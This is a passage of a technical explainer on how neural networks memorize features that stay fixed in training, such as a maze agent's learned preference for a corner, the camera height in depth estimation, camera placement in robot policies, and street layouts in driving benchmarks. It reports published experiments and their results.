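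This still requires someone to let the program change the cheese's position. The program also needs a good estimate of the best possible reward. In a more complicated game with several kinds of object, poor estimates made one regret-based method do worse than ordinary training.

### Inside the maze network

Mini and colleagues looked for representations of both the cheese and the corner in one of the maze networks, which was trained with the cheese always in the top-right five-by-five block. The network's input is a small colour image of the whole maze. It has 15 convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the image, and it has no memory.

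The most informative mazes have a *decision square*, where the path to the cheese and the path to the top-right corner separate. Mini and colleagues collected 5,239 runs through such mazes, all with the cheese outside the training block. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of these runs. In many of the others it headed for the top right, and in some mazes it reached neither the cheese nor the corner.

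Three distances helped predict whether the mouse would reach the cheese: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese, and the number of steps between the decision square and the cheese. The mouse was less likely to reach the cheese as each distance increased. A statistical model using all three was right in 82.4 percent of cases, compared with 71.4 percent for always guessing that the mouse would reach the cheese. Accuracy fell to 75.9 percent when the distance from the cheese to the corner was left out, but fell by less than one percentage point when one of the others was left out instead.

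The distance to the corner should not matter to an agent whose only reward is cheese. Its influence suggests that the cheese affects the mouse's moves more when it is near where the cheese was during training. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, an earlier blog post about the work by Turner, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), gives an example. The mouse made a detour of four squares to get the cheese in one maze, but would not make a detour of two squares in another where the cheese was further from the corner.

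About halfway through the network, its activity consists of 128 *channels*, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. Mini and colleagues inspected the channels by eye as they moved the cheese around, and found that 11 of them tracked its location. In channel 55, for instance, the numbers were positive around the cheese, and this positive patch moved with it.

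A network can contain information that it never uses, so they also tested whether these channels affected the mouse's moves. They ran the network on one maze and replaced the activity of the 11 channels with their activity recorded in another maze. If the channels mainly carry the cheese's position, the replacement should change the mouse's moves mostly when the cheese is in a different place in the second maze. Across 200 mazes, the most likely move at the decision square changed in 40 percent of cases when the cheese positions differed, and in 11 percent when they matched.

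The 11 percent shows that the channels also carry other information. The contrast was weaker on a broader measure, the average change in move probabilities over every square of 30 mazes. The average change was 1.26 percent when the second maze was chosen without regard to the cheese's position and 0.88 percent when the cheese was in the same place. For 11 other channels picked at random, the changes were 0.54 and 0.60 percent, respectively. The averages may be so small because most squares in a maze offer no choice between cheese and corner.

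The researchers could also redirect the mouse by changing one of the 32,768 values at that stage of the network. When they set a value in channel 55 to +5.5, the mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked best for places near the path to the top-right corner and often failed for places far from it. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better, but moving the actual cheese worked better still, so the network must have had other ways of using the cheese's position that the researchers had not found.

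The blog post describes these channels as part of the mouse's motivation to seek cheese. One reader objected that channel 55 might only encode where the cheese is, so the edit would change the network's information but not its goal. Turner replied that he counted a change in the agent's information about the cheese's location as a change in its cheese-seeking motivation. Under either description, the network reads the cheese's position from the image and uses it to choose moves.

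Another edit removed most of the cheese's effect on the mouse. Mini and colleagues recorded the network's activity at the start of a maze with the cheese present, then again without it, and took the difference. When they subtracted this difference at every later step, the mouse became much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the decision square. In many mazes it behaved as if there were no cheese and headed for the top right. The same difference worked in other mazes, provided the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the original maze.

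They made a similar edit for the corner, using the difference in activity between a maze whose open path reached further into the top-right corner and the original maze. Adding this edit made the mouse more likely to go to the corner, but subtracting it did not make the mouse less likely to. When they both added the corner edit and subtracted the cheese edit, both effects appeared, which suggests that the two influences are at least partly separate.

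In this network, perception of the cheese competes with a stored preference for the corner to determine the next move. The warehouse robot could settle on a height in between, but the mouse usually has to take one path or the other, so a network that relies partly on what it sees and partly on what it has stored succeeds in some mazes and fails in others. A few tests with the cheese close to the corner could easily suggest that the network had learned to find cheese anywhere.

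The CoinRun agent that Trinh and colleagues examined may have had no such competition, since they found no sign of the coin in its later layers. This could be because the agent could finish every training level without detecting the coin. The mouse had to see the cheese to finish its maze, because the cheese moved around within its five-by-five block. A network that has memorized something that never varied in training may therefore have no unused perception of it for an edit to bring out.

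Later work on the same maze network examined the competition at the last convolutional layer, just before the layers that choose the move. Some channels there signal a direction, such as "up" or "right". When the cheese was inside the training block, a strong "right" signal at a decision square meant that the cheese was to the right, and the mouse went that way. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went right in 98 percent of the mazes with a strong "right" signal, but the cheese was to the right in only 33 percent of them. In the rest, the signal usually pointed towards the corner. The final layers responded to the signal in the same way in both cases, so the error arose before those layers.

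Switching off the "up" channel in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner raised the mouse's success rate from 40 to 52 percent, so the channel was partly responsible for leading the mouse away from the cheese. The mouse still failed in nearly half the mazes, and several other channels in the same layer also carry signals for a direction, so the preference for the corner used in training is probably spread across many of them.

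## Depth networks and robots that assume a fixed camera

A camera on a car or beside a robot arm usually stays where it was mounted, so its height and angle are the same in every training image, like the position of the coin in CoinRun, and a network can memorize them. This matters most when the network has to estimate distance, because a single image doesn't show how far away things are, and a small car nearby can look the same as a large one further away. The network needs another fact to estimate the distance, which it can either memorize or work out from the rest of the image.

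### Two ways to get distance from one image

One way uses apparent size. If an object is H metres tall and takes up h pixels in the image, its distance is

Z = fH/h

where f is the camera's focal length in pixels, which sets how large things appear. The formula requires the object's real height, but a network can recognize a car and recall how tall cars usually are.

The other way uses the point where the object meets the ground. On a flat road, this point is closer to the horizon the further away the object is. If the camera is Y metres above the road and the contact point is y pixels below the horizon, the distance is

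Z = fY/y

This works for objects of any size, but it requires knowing the camera's height. It also requires knowing the camera's pitch, the angle by which the camera tilts up or down, because the pitch determines where the horizon is in the image.

With a focal length of 800 pixels and a camera 1.5 metres above the road, a car 20 metres away meets the road 800 · 1.5 / 20 = 60 pixels below the horizon in the image. If the camera is moved to a delivery robot, 0.75 metres above the road, the same car meets the road only 30 pixels below the horizon. A network that still uses 1.5 metres estimates 800 · 1.5 / 30 = 40 metres, twice the true distance. On a truck, with the camera at 2.25 metres, the contact point is 90 pixels below the horizon and the network estimates 13.3 metres. The estimate is always the true distance multiplied by the old camera height and divided by the new one.

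A stored pitch causes a different error. Tilting the camera down by 0.7 degrees moves the picture up by about 10 pixels. If the network keeps the old horizon, it estimates 24 metres for the car at 20 metres and 60 metres for a car at 40. The error grows quickly with distance because the contact points of distant objects are close to the horizon.

### Cars pasted into street images

In *How Do Neural Networks See Depth in Single Images?*, van Dijk and de Croon (2019) tested which cue networks use. They studied MonoDepth, a network that estimates the distance of every point in an image and was trained on KITTI, a set of street images from a camera fixed to a car. They cut cars out of some images and pasted them into empty spaces in others, as if at one to three times their original distance. In one set of images, both the size and the position of the pasted car changed with distance, as they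 would in reality. In a second set only the position changed, and in a third only the size.

When both position and size changed, MonoDepth's estimates were close to correct. When only the position changed, it slightly overestimated the distance and its estimates varied more. When only the size changed, its estimate stayed the same, even for a car shrunk to a third of its size. Three other networks, trained in different ways, also failed to respond to size alone.

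These networks therefore needed the camera's height and pitch. The height was practically constant in KITTI, but the pitch varied a little as the car bounced and the road sloped. To see whether MonoDepth tracked the pitch, van Dijk and de Croon extended the road surface in its depth map to infinite distance to find the horizon it implied. They compared this with the true horizon in 1,892 images. For each pixel that the true horizon moved, the implied horizon moved 0.60 pixels on average, whereas full correction for pitch would have moved it one pixel.

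The true horizon moved by only about 10 pixels in either direction, and errors in measuring it could have lowered the slope. So van Dijk and de Croon ran a second test, in which they cropped the images at different heights to imitate tilting the camera by two to three degrees. The slope was 0.71, and the estimated distances to obstacles also changed with the crop.

They had expected the network to correct for pitch either fully or not at all, but it must have corrected partially in many images, much as the two-number network in the warehouse example read half of the shelf's height and stored the other half. Full correction in 71 percent of images and none in the rest would also give an average slope of 0.71, but the correlation between the true and implied shifts could then be no higher than √0.71, or 0.84, and it was 0.92. If the slope of 0.71 also applied to cars, a 10-pixel shift would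 leave 2.9 pixels uncorrected, and the car at 40 metres would appear to be at about 44. Small changes in pitch would then cause errors too small to notice in an ordinary test, while larger changes would cause serious ones.

Van Dijk and de Croon suggest that the cause may be too little variation in the training images or the design of convolutional networks, which handle a shifted object more easily than a resized one. A replication, *How Do Vision Transformers See Depth in Single Images?*, tested a transformer called DPT, which corrected for pitch better than MonoDepth and used size as well as position. DPT had also trained on more varied images, so the comparison doesn't show whether the data or the design made the difference.

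### Raising and lowering the camera

Cropping can't imitate a change in camera height. A small tilt moves everything in the image by about the same number of pixels, but raising the camera moves nearby objects more than distant ones. In *CHARM3R*, Kumar, Guo and colleagues (2025) used a driving simulator to make images from different heights. They trained detectors on images taken at car height to draw a three-dimensional box around each car in a single image, then tested them with the camera up to 0.70 metres lower or 0.76 metres higher.

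The main score is average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more cars with fewer false alarms. A detection counts only if the predicted and true boxes overlap by at least 70 percent. For a car four metres long, an error of 0.7 metres along its length is enough to fail. The score of GUP Net, a standard detector, fell from 53.8 to 9.5 with the lowest camera and to 7.2 with the highest. Replacing its depth estimates with the true depths raised these scores to 34.8 and 39.0. Correcting the boxes' sizes, or their sideways or vertical positions, helped much less.

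GUP Net uses regression to predict depth directly from the image. At a single camera height, objects lower in the image are closer. Raising the camera by ΔH metres moves an object at distance z down by fΔH/z pixels, where f is the focal length in pixels, so the network underestimates its distance. If the estimate falls by β metres for each pixel the object moves down, the error is −βfΔH/z. Lowering the camera makes the network overestimate the distance.

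GUP Net's average errors had these signs but were only about half a metre. If it had relied entirely on the ground formula with a stored height of about 1.5 metres, it would have placed a car 20 metres from the highest camera almost 7 metres too close. It must therefore have used other cues too, perhaps including apparent size.

Kumar and colleagues also built a version that predicts each car's contact point and calculates the distance from the ground formula, using the camera's new height. This version made the opposite error, putting cars too far away when the camera was higher. Their proof of this trend includes the new height but treats the contact point's shift as negligible. In fact, the shift exactly offsets the change in height:

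f(Y + ΔH) / (y + fΔH/z) = z

The correct contact point would produce no error. More likely, the network's predicted contact point doesn't move far enough when the camera moves, so the network has partly memorized where contact points were at the training height.

CHARM3R averages the two estimates inside the detector, so their errors largely cancel. The table gives average precision at three camera heights and the average depth error at the lowest and highest.

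| Detector | 0.70 m lower | Training height | 0.76 m higher | Depth error, lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUP Net | 9.5 | 53.8 | 7.2 | +0.53 m, −0.63 m |
| GUP Net, given the camera's geometry as an input | 8.4 | 55.6 | 10.1 | +0.55 m, −0.63 m |
| Ground formula only | 1.0 | 26.6 | 5.4 | −0.80 m, +0.55 m |
| CHARM3R | 19.5 | 55.7 | 27.3 | +0.07 m, −0.02 m |
| GUP Net trained at the test height | 71.0 | 53.8 | 62.3 | +0.03 m, +0.03 m |

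Giving GUP Net the camera's geometry as an input hardly helped. The height never varied, so nothing in training required the network to learn what that input meant. CHARM3R builds the formula into the detector, so the height does affect the answer. When the researchers replaced the simple average of the two estimates with learned weights, the scores at the new heights fell back to 8.3 and 9.5, because the weights fitted the single training height.

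CHARM3R still scores far below a detector trained at the right height. Its average error is close to zero partly because errors in opposite directions cancel, so individual boxes can still be wrong. In a test on real images, where detectors were trained at a camera height of 1.51 metres and tested on a robot's camera at 0.75 metres, CHARM3R raised the score for cars from 0.02 to only 0.30, even with a looser overlap requirement. The two datasets differ in many ways besides camera height. Adding training images from the lowest camera improved detection at that height but not at the highest, so randomization needs to cover the heights at which the detector will be used.

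### Cameras held level

Camera tilt is also nearly constant in training photographs from many sources, because people usually hold cameras level. In *Breaking the Horizontal Prior*, Tang, Xia and colleagues (2026) estimated the tilt of 20,000 photographs and found that most were close to horizontal. They then rotated the images in five depth benchmarks. The average error of Depth Anything V2, a widely used depth network, rose from 9.6 percent of the true distance on level images to 10.9 percent with rotations of up to 15 degrees, and to 12.7 percent with rotations of up to 90 degrees.

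Training a similar network on randomly rotated images reduced its error at the widest range of rotations from 13.5 to 11.9 percent, but raised its error on level images from 10.0 to 10.4 percent. A method that also trained the network on tasks whose answers don't depend on rotation, such as detecting whether one object partly hides another, reached 10.6 percent on rotated images and 9.9 percent on level ones.

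Vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, have a related problem. In most photographs, objects higher in the picture are further away. Min, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Why Far Looks Up*, sorted the depth questions in an existing benchmark by whether this rule gave the right answer. The rule was right for 81 percent of the questions and wrong for 11 percent. The largest model they tested, Qwen3-VL-235B, answered 73 percent of the first group correctly but 42 percent of the second.

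The correct depth can still be *decodable*, meaning recoverable from the network's internal activity, whether or not the network uses it. *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models* (Zou and Marttinen, 2026) tested a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on artificial scenes where vertical position pointed to the wrong object. The model chose the closer object only 43 percent of the time, but a simple classifier could identify it from the model's internal activity in 99 percent of cases. Strengthening this depth signal inside the model raised its accuracy to 71 percent. The same edit helped some other models less and made two Gemma models worse on real photographs. Unlike the CoinRun agent, whose later layers showed no sign of the coin, Qwen3-VL-8B carried the relevant information in its internal activity but often followed a rule about typical photographs instead.

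### Robots that find the camera from the background

A robot arm that works from a separate camera has to turn what the image shows into movements relative to its own base. This requires knowing where the camera is relative to the robot. In *Do You Know Where Your Camera Is?*, Jiang, Ji and colleagues (2025) studied how policies get this information in imitation learning, where a network learns to copy the actions in recorded demonstrations.

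The experiments use six simulated tasks, such as lifting a block and rolling a ball, with cameras placed at many angles. Each task has a fixed and a randomized version. In the fixed version, the robot always stands in the same place relative to the table and floor. A policy can therefore use the table's edges to infer where the camera is, and from that where the robot's base is, without observing the robot. In the randomized version, the robot's position on the table and the table's position on the floor both vary, so the policy can no longer infer the base's position from the background.

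A policy called ACT did worse in the randomized version of all six tasks. The randomized scenes also contain more variation to learn, so this alone doesn't prove that ACT had relied on the background. But giving the policy the camera's position helped most in the randomized scenes, as expected if the background had been supplying that information in the fixed ones. Jiang and colleagues conclude that policies without camera information use static backgrounds as a shortcut, which fails when the workspace or the camera changes.

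ACT and two other policies received the camera's position as six extra numbers for every pixel. Three give the direction d of the line from the camera through that pixel, and the other three give the cross product p × d, where p is any point on the line. Together, the six numbers specify the line exactly. The table gives each policy's success rate in percent, first without these numbers and then with them.

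| Task | ACT | Diffusion Policy | SmolVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 33.6 to 60.6 | 29.1 to 51.1 | 19.6 to 54.4 |
| Pick Place Can | 26.7 to 30.9 | 23.1 to 39.3 | 56.0 to 70.0 |
| Assembly Square | 10.8 to 18.7 | 2.0 to 2.4 | 22.0 to 26.4 |
| Push | 29.9 to 37.5 | 20.0 to 30.3 | 39.0 to 43.8 |
| Lift Upright | 22.9 to 34.6 | 9.5 to 20.7 | 23.6 to 33.4 |
| Roll Ball | 28.7 to 29.7 | 19.9 to 23.7 | 27.6 to 30.4 |

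The same kind of input had done little for GUP Net, but here the camera moved during training, so the policies could learn to use it. Giving the policies the camera's position pixel by pixel helped, but giving it as a single compressed item had no visible benefit. Policies without the information could catch up, but only with several times as many training cameras. Jiang and colleagues also tested a real robot arm, with green cloth over the background to remove fixed cues. Camera information improved ACT and Diffusion Policy on all three tasks, though each setting had only 21 attempts.

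### Training on two views of the same moment

Measuring the camera's position is not always practical. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies*, instead trained a policy to choose the same action from different views. Their policy is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They reset a simulator to moments from recorded demonstrations and rendered each moment twice, once from the usual camera and once from a moved one, so the correct action was the same for both images.

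The VLA starts from random numbers and adjusts them in steps until they describe a movement. At each step, the network outputs a direction of adjustment, and ordinary training pulls this output towards a target u. Huang and colleagues added a penalty for any difference between the outputs for the two views. If m is the average of the two outputs and d is half their difference, the loss is

‖m − u‖² + k‖d‖²

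The penalty raises k from 1 to about 2.8. The target stays the same, but disagreement between the views counts nearly three times as much. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Training | Usual camera | Moved cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Usual camera only | 91.1 | 16.8 |
| Mixed cameras, no pairs | 78.7 | 74.7 |
| Paired views, no penalty | 93.6 | 79.8 |
| Paired views with penalty | 94.2 | 87.2 |
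| Penalty applied to mismatched pairs | 50.8 | 25.8 |

Simply mixing cameras lowered success at the usual viewpoint by about 12 percentage points, although that policy also trained on a different dataset. The paired method did not lower it when the training views covered the same range of camera positions as the test, but did when Huang and colleagues restricted that range. With the restricted range, the penalty still helped with cameras further around the scene or further away than in training, but it made results worse at a camera elevation of 15 degrees when the training elevations were 0 and 8 degrees.

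Only the camera moved in these tests, so the policy may still have inferred the camera's position from the fixed background. Huang and colleagues also withheld the wrist camera's images from the policy throughout, because those images don't change when the outside camera moves and would have given the policy another way to succeed.

On a real arm with cameras in new places, the penalty raised successes from 48 to 67 out of 90. At the camera positions used in training, there were 80 successes without the penalty and 79 with it. The hardest task was taking headphones off a stand, where the penalty raised successes from 5 to 14 out of 30. Many of the remaining failures occurred when the new view hid the thin headband just before the gripper reached it.

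## Driving models that remember the roads they trained on

A driving network can learn to recognize a street and recall where its lanes go. This works because a street's buildings and signs make it recognizable, and its layout usually stays the same for years. The network can't store a single layout the way it can store a single camera height, because layouts differ from street to street.

This lookup is useful in two tasks. In *online mapping*, a network uses current readings from a car's cameras and other sensors to draw the lane dividers, road edges and pedestrian crossings around the car, without a ready-made map. In *end-to-end driving*, one network turns the sensor readings into a planned path for the next few seconds. It may also draw a map, but it is scored only on the path.

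### The same streets in training and test

Researchers usually assign whole drives to either the training set or the test set. This works for detecting cars and pedestrians, which will mostly have moved by the next drive, but roads stay the same, so a model can be tested on roads it trained on. The nuScenes dataset, for instance, contains 1,000 drives from about five square kilometres of Boston and Singapore, so its cars passed many streets repeatedly. If five other drives pass the same spot as a test drive, and each has a 70 percent chance of being in the training set, the chance that at least one of them is in the training set is 1 − 0.3⁵, or about 99.8 percent.

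Lilja, Fu and colleagues (2023) measured the geographic overlap between training and evaluation data in *Localization Is All You Evaluate*. In nuScenes, 79.4 percent of the validation samples and 85.5 percent of the test samples were within five metres of a training sample. In Argoverse 2, a larger dataset from six US cities, the figures were 45.0 and 41.9 percent.

They then made a *geographic split* of each dataset, in which the training and test scenes come from different neighbourhoods of the same cities. Only about 1 percent of the nuScenes test samples were still close to a training sample, and none of the Argoverse 2 test samples were.

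The score for online mapping is again average precision. A predicted line counts as correct if its average distance from the true line is below a threshold, and the score is averaged over thresholds of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 metres. On nuScenes, a leading network, MapTRv2, scored 72.7 with the original split and 26.2 with the geographic one. On Argoverse 2, its score fell from 65.3 to 55.2. When Lilja and colleagues held out whole cities or districts, it averaged 21.4 on nuScenes and 45.5 on Argoverse 2.

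Some of the drop could come from harder test streets, since a new split changes the test data as well as the training data. But Lilja and colleagues also trained MapTRv2 on four times as many images from the same nuScenes drives, for about the same number of training steps. This raised its score by up to 24.9 points on the original split but by at most 0.7 points on the geographic one, so the network improved almost entirely on the streets shown in the extra images.

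Some networks also drew parts of roads that were hidden from view. In one example, a network called MapTR correctly drew the edge of a side road that was hidden in every image, and a lane divider behind some trucks and barriers. MapTR uses images from a single moment, so it couldn't have detected these features earlier in the drive. After training on the geographic split, it missed them.

### Familiar and unfamiliar places in one test set

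Another way to measure the effect is to take one trained network and sort its test scenes by how much of the ground the training drives covered. Lengerer, Pechinger and colleagues (2026) did this in *AerialFusionMapNet* with the original nuScenes validation set. They counted a scene as inside the training area if training drives had covered at least 80 percent of the ground to be mapped, and as outside if the drives had covered at most 20 percent. The last column shows scores for networks they trained and tested on a geographic split.

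| Area to be mapped | Inside training area | Partly inside | Outside | Geographic split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 by 30 metres | 87.2 | 62.8 | 54.0 | 54.7 |
| 100 by 50 metres | 90.1 | 36.1 | 39.3 | 53.0 |

For the smaller area, the network scored almost the same outside the training area as on the geographic split. This suggests that the geographic split measures how well the network handles unfamiliar roads and isn't simply harder. For the larger area, the network lost more than half its score outside the training area and did worse there than on the geographic split. The gap between those last two scores may not mean much, because only 202 of the 6,019 samples were outside the training area.

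Unlike most mapping networks, this one also received an aerial photograph of each place along with the camera images. The photograph of a given place is identical in training and validation, so the network could easily use it to recall what it had memorized about that place. The breakdown may therefore overstate how much a network with only cameras would remember.

The difference between the splits persists in newer networks. Zheng, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) report that their network, *MapLightning*, scores 77.7 on the original nuScenes split and 35.3 on the geographic split that Lilja and colleagues made. For Argoverse 2, the corresponding scores are 78.0 and 63.3. MapLightning beat an earlier network, MapTracker, by only 1.6 points on the original nuScenes split but by 7.8 points on the geographic one. A real improvement in perceiving the road barely affects the score when every network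 can recall most of the test streets.

Few dispute that overlap between training and test locations inflates scores in online mapping. Löwens, Funke and colleagues (2025) wrote in *PseudoMapTrainer* that results on the original nuScenes split demonstrate memorization rather than generalization. Three of the same researchers later reached a different conclusion about end-to-end driving, where a network could remember the road without needing that memory to plan a good path.

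### Comparing driving networks on the same scenes

NAVSIMv1 is a standard benchmark for end-to-end driving, with recorded scenes from Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. The network sees one moment of a drive and plans a path for the next four seconds. A simulator then moves the car along this path while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The score runs from 0 to 100 and has the form

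score = 100 × (no collision at fault) × (stays on the road) × (weighted average of safety margin, progress and comfort)

A path that leaves the road scores zero, however good it is otherwise.

Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, found that 89.6 percent of the NAVSIMv1 test scenes are within four metres of a training scene. They made a geographic split that reduces this to 0.2 percent and keeps all four cities in both sets. They tested three networks that use sensors:

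- DiffusionDrive uses cameras and lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances.
- Latent TransFuser (LTF) uses only cameras. Like DiffusionDrive, it also learns to draw a map.
- DrivoR, which Kirby, Boulch and colleagues (2026), in *Driving on Registers*, introduced, compresses the camera images into a small set of vectors, then proposes several paths and picks the best. It does not learn to draw a map.

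For comparison, they also tested Ego-MLP, which receives only the car's own motion and recent path and therefore can't recognize a place.

Testing each network on its own split's test set would be misleading, because an easier test set could hide a drop in score caused by unfamiliar streets. Ego-MLP scored 64.9 on the original test set and 67.2 on the geographic one, probably because the two sets contain different mixes of scenes.

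Poh and colleagues therefore trained two versions of each network, one on each split, and compared them on the 7,941 scenes that were in neither training set and in at least one test set: 1,974 from both test sets, 2,549 from the original test set and the geographic validation set, and 3,418 from the original validation set and the geographic test set. The version trained on the original split had often trained on other drives along the same streets as these scenes. The two training sets were almost the same size, at 85,109 and 83,945 scenes.

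They also checked whether any of the original training drives had passed within five metres of each scene in the same direction. At least one had for 6,769 scenes, and none had for the other 1,172. In the table, a loss is how many points lower the version from the geographic split scored.

| Network | Original split | Geographic split | Loss | Loss where a training drive had passed | Loss elsewhere |
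|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 87.45 | 81.39 | 6.1 | 6.9 | 0.7 |
| LTF | 81.02 | 77.19 | 3.8 | 5.0 | −2.8 |
| DrivoR | 93.16 | 89.72 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| Ego-MLP | 64.34 | 62.82 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

The last column is a check on whether the original training set was simply better, in which case its networks should do better everywhere. The three networks with sensors had a clear advantage only where a training drive had passed. The advantage was largest within two metres of a training drive and too small to distinguish from zero beyond five metres.

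LTF did better in places without a training drive when trained on the geographic split. The difference came almost entirely from about ten drives by a single vehicle in Singapore. The geographic training set may have helped because it contains more scenes from Singapore, where people drive on the left.

Within Singapore, Boston and Pittsburgh, each network with sensors had a larger advantage in places where a training drive had passed. Only DrivoR's result in Boston could easily be chance. These results make it less likely that the pattern arose only because familiar places were concentrated in cities where the original training set was more useful for other reasons. Las Vegas had too few places without a training drive to test. DiffusionDrive and LTF had three training runs per split, and their results held for every pairing of runs across the splits. DrivoR and Ego-MLP had only one run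 per split.

Poh and colleagues also looked at scenes that only the original version of DiffusionDrive had trained on. Its advantage there was about 7 points, almost the same as the 6.9 points for new scenes in familiar places. Training on another drive past the same place helped this network nearly as much as training on the test scene itself.

Most of the loss came from scenes in which the models scored zero. With the geographic split, the share of these scenes rose from 5.4 to 10.6 percent for DiffusionDrive and from 2.7 to 5.5 percent for DrivoR. DiffusionDrive's average score on the remaining scenes fell by only 1.4 points. About half of DrivoR's total loss came from paths that left the road by less than half a metre, so a small error in the path can reduce a scene's score to zero. DiffusionDrive lost more from larger departures, and DiffusionDrive and LTF also had more collisions.

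### Maps of ground that no camera sees

A higher score in familiar places doesn't show what a network has stored. Poh and colleagues could check this more directly because DiffusionDrive and LTF also draw maps. About 65 percent of the mapped area was outside the camera images or hidden behind something. Both networks use only input from the current moment, so they could map that area correctly only by guessing or by using information stored in their weights.

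The measure is intersection over union, the area shared by the predicted and true shapes divided by the total area they cover together. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the shapes don't overlap.

| Network and map element | Original split, visible | Original split, hidden | Geographic split, visible | Geographic split, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive, road | 0.659 | 0.654 | 0.538 | 0.480 |
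| LTF, road | 0.634 | 0.594 | 0.538 | 0.396 |
| DiffusionDrive, lane centre lines | 0.324 | 0.354 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| LTF, lane centre lines | 0.245 | 0.263 | 0.106 | 0.073 |

Some hidden road is easy to guess because roads usually continue beyond the edge of the picture. The networks from the geographic split show how well guessing works, and they were less accurate where the ground was hidden. The networks from the original split drew hidden road almost as well as visible road, and they drew lane centre lines slightly better where they couldn't see them. Guessing can't easily explain this, but recalling a memorized map would produce it, because the map is equally good whether or not something blocks the view.

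In one scene, the map labels left out an area that looked drivable in the camera images. The networks trained on the geographic split marked it as road, while those trained on the original split left it out, as the labels did. The original-split networks had apparently stored the labels for that place and reproduced them even where the images suggested otherwise.

Networks can draw maps from memory without using them to drive, and some of the networks drove well with poor maps. Poh and colleagues therefore retrained DiffusionDrive and LTF without the *map loss*, the part of the training objective that penalizes errors in the map. If the networks stored street layouts only because they had to draw them, the difference between the splits should have disappeared. But it only went from 5.6 to 5.5 points for DiffusionDrive, in a single pair of runs, and it increased from 3.5 to 5.8 for LTF. LTF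 got worse on both splits without the map loss, but more so on the geographic one.

The difference can persist because the recorded paths also contain information about the road. Each shows where a human driver went on a particular street, and a network that recognizes the street can recall that path without a map. In Boston, for instance, all the training drives took the same path across a wide intersection with no lane markings. Both networks trained on the original split followed this path, while LTF trained on the geographic split turned right and drove off the road. DrivoR's results also support this explanation, since it never learned to draw maps but still did better on familiar streets.

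Poh and colleagues also tested SparseDrive, a driving network that draws maps, on nuScenes. With a geographic split, its mapping score fell from 55.1 to 22.3, its collision rate rose from 0.08 to 0.79 percent, and the average error in its planned path grew from 0.61 to 0.76 metres. Each version was tested on its own split's test set, so this comparison is weaker than the one on NAVSIMv1. SparseDrive's score for detecting objects such as cars also fell, from 41.8 to 32.8. Most of those objects would not have been there on an earlier drive, so some of the decline may have causes other than remembered streets.

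### A held-out city with no loss

Three months earlier, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) had concluded in *Driving on Memory* that memorized locations were unlikely to be the main reason for high driving scores. Their main experiment tested how well a network could drive without seeing the current traffic. They replaced DrivoR's camera input with stored image information from up to ten earlier drives past the same place, and retrained the part that plans the path. This version scored 91.1 on NAVSIMv1, compared with 93.7 for DrivoR with cameras and 72.9 with neither cameras nor stored drives.

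The earlier drives show the road layout but not the cars that are there now. The network still avoided most collisions, partly because it drove cautiously and partly because the car's own motion often showed that the human driver was already braking. Knowing the road and the car's current motion is therefore enough to get most of the NAVSIMv1 score. The network got the road layout from an external store that the researchers built, but a network that had stored the layout in its weights could presumably benefit too.

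To test whether the ordinary DrivoR did this, Löwens and colleagues removed all Pittsburgh scenes from its training data and tested it only in Pittsburgh. They used NAVSIMv2, a harder version of the benchmark with a different scoring formula. DrivoR scored 39.0 after training on all four cities and 42.7 after training without Pittsburgh. They repeated the test with two towns in Bench2Drive, a driving simulator that keeps sending the network new images as it drives. DrivoR's driving score was 61.0 with the towns in its training data and 61.2 without them. If its performance had depended mainly on remembered streets, both scores should have dropped sharply.

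Poh and colleagues repeated the Pittsburgh experiment with DiffusionDrive and LTF on the NAVSIMv1 test scenes and got the opposite result. When Pittsburgh was left out of training, the two networks lost 10.8 and 10.6 points there but less than one point in the other cities. Ego-MLP lost 3.3 points in Pittsburgh. Removing a whole city also removes its general style of streets and buildings, so these losses don't come only from having no memorized locations there. The geographic split avoids this problem by keeping part of every city in the training data.

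The two Pittsburgh experiments differ in the networks and scenes they used. NAVSIMv2 has two stages. The first uses recorded scenes, as NAVSIMv1 does, and the second uses artificial images that show the scene from positions away from the recorded path. Löwens and colleagues reported a combined score for both stages. Poh and colleagues used only recorded scenes, including those from the first stage of NAVSIMv2. In that stage, DiffusionDrive lost 19.4 points in Pittsburgh and LTF lost 15.9.

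The choice of network probably doesn't explain the whole disagreement. Poh and colleagues did not train DrivoR without Pittsburgh, but their geographic split covered part of the city. In Pittsburgh, DrivoR lost 9.1 points in places where a training drive had passed and 1.4 points elsewhere, so it seems to have stored something about the streets in its training drives.

The artificial images might explain more, because having trained on a street would help less if the network failed to recognize it from an unfamiliar position or recalled a path that doesn't fit where the car now is. But the recorded scenes also count towards the combined score, so a large loss on them should have shown up unless the second stage made up for it. Chance may also have played a part. The first stage has only 174 scenes from Pittsburgh, taken from 19 drives, and the margins of error that Poh and colleagues give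 for their own networks on these scenes are wider than the 3.7 points DrivoR gained.

The two conclusions also conflict less than they seem to. Löwens and colleagues rejected memorization as the *primary* explanation for DrivoR's performance, and DrivoR still scored 89.72 on streets it had never trained on. Most of its score doesn't depend on remembering the street, but about three points may. That is enough to affect comparisons between methods, since three of the leading networks on NAVSIMv1 score between 93.5 and 93.8. Remembering streets might help a car that stays in one city, but these scores would still overstate how well it drives elsewhere.

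Testing a DrivoR trained without Pittsburgh on the recorded scenes alone would show whether the network or the artificial images made the difference. DiffusionDrive can't run on the artificial images because they lack lidar readings. LTF needs only cameras, but Poh and colleagues did not test it on those images, so whether remembering streets raises its scores there too is unknown.

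## Robot arms that reach for where an object used to be

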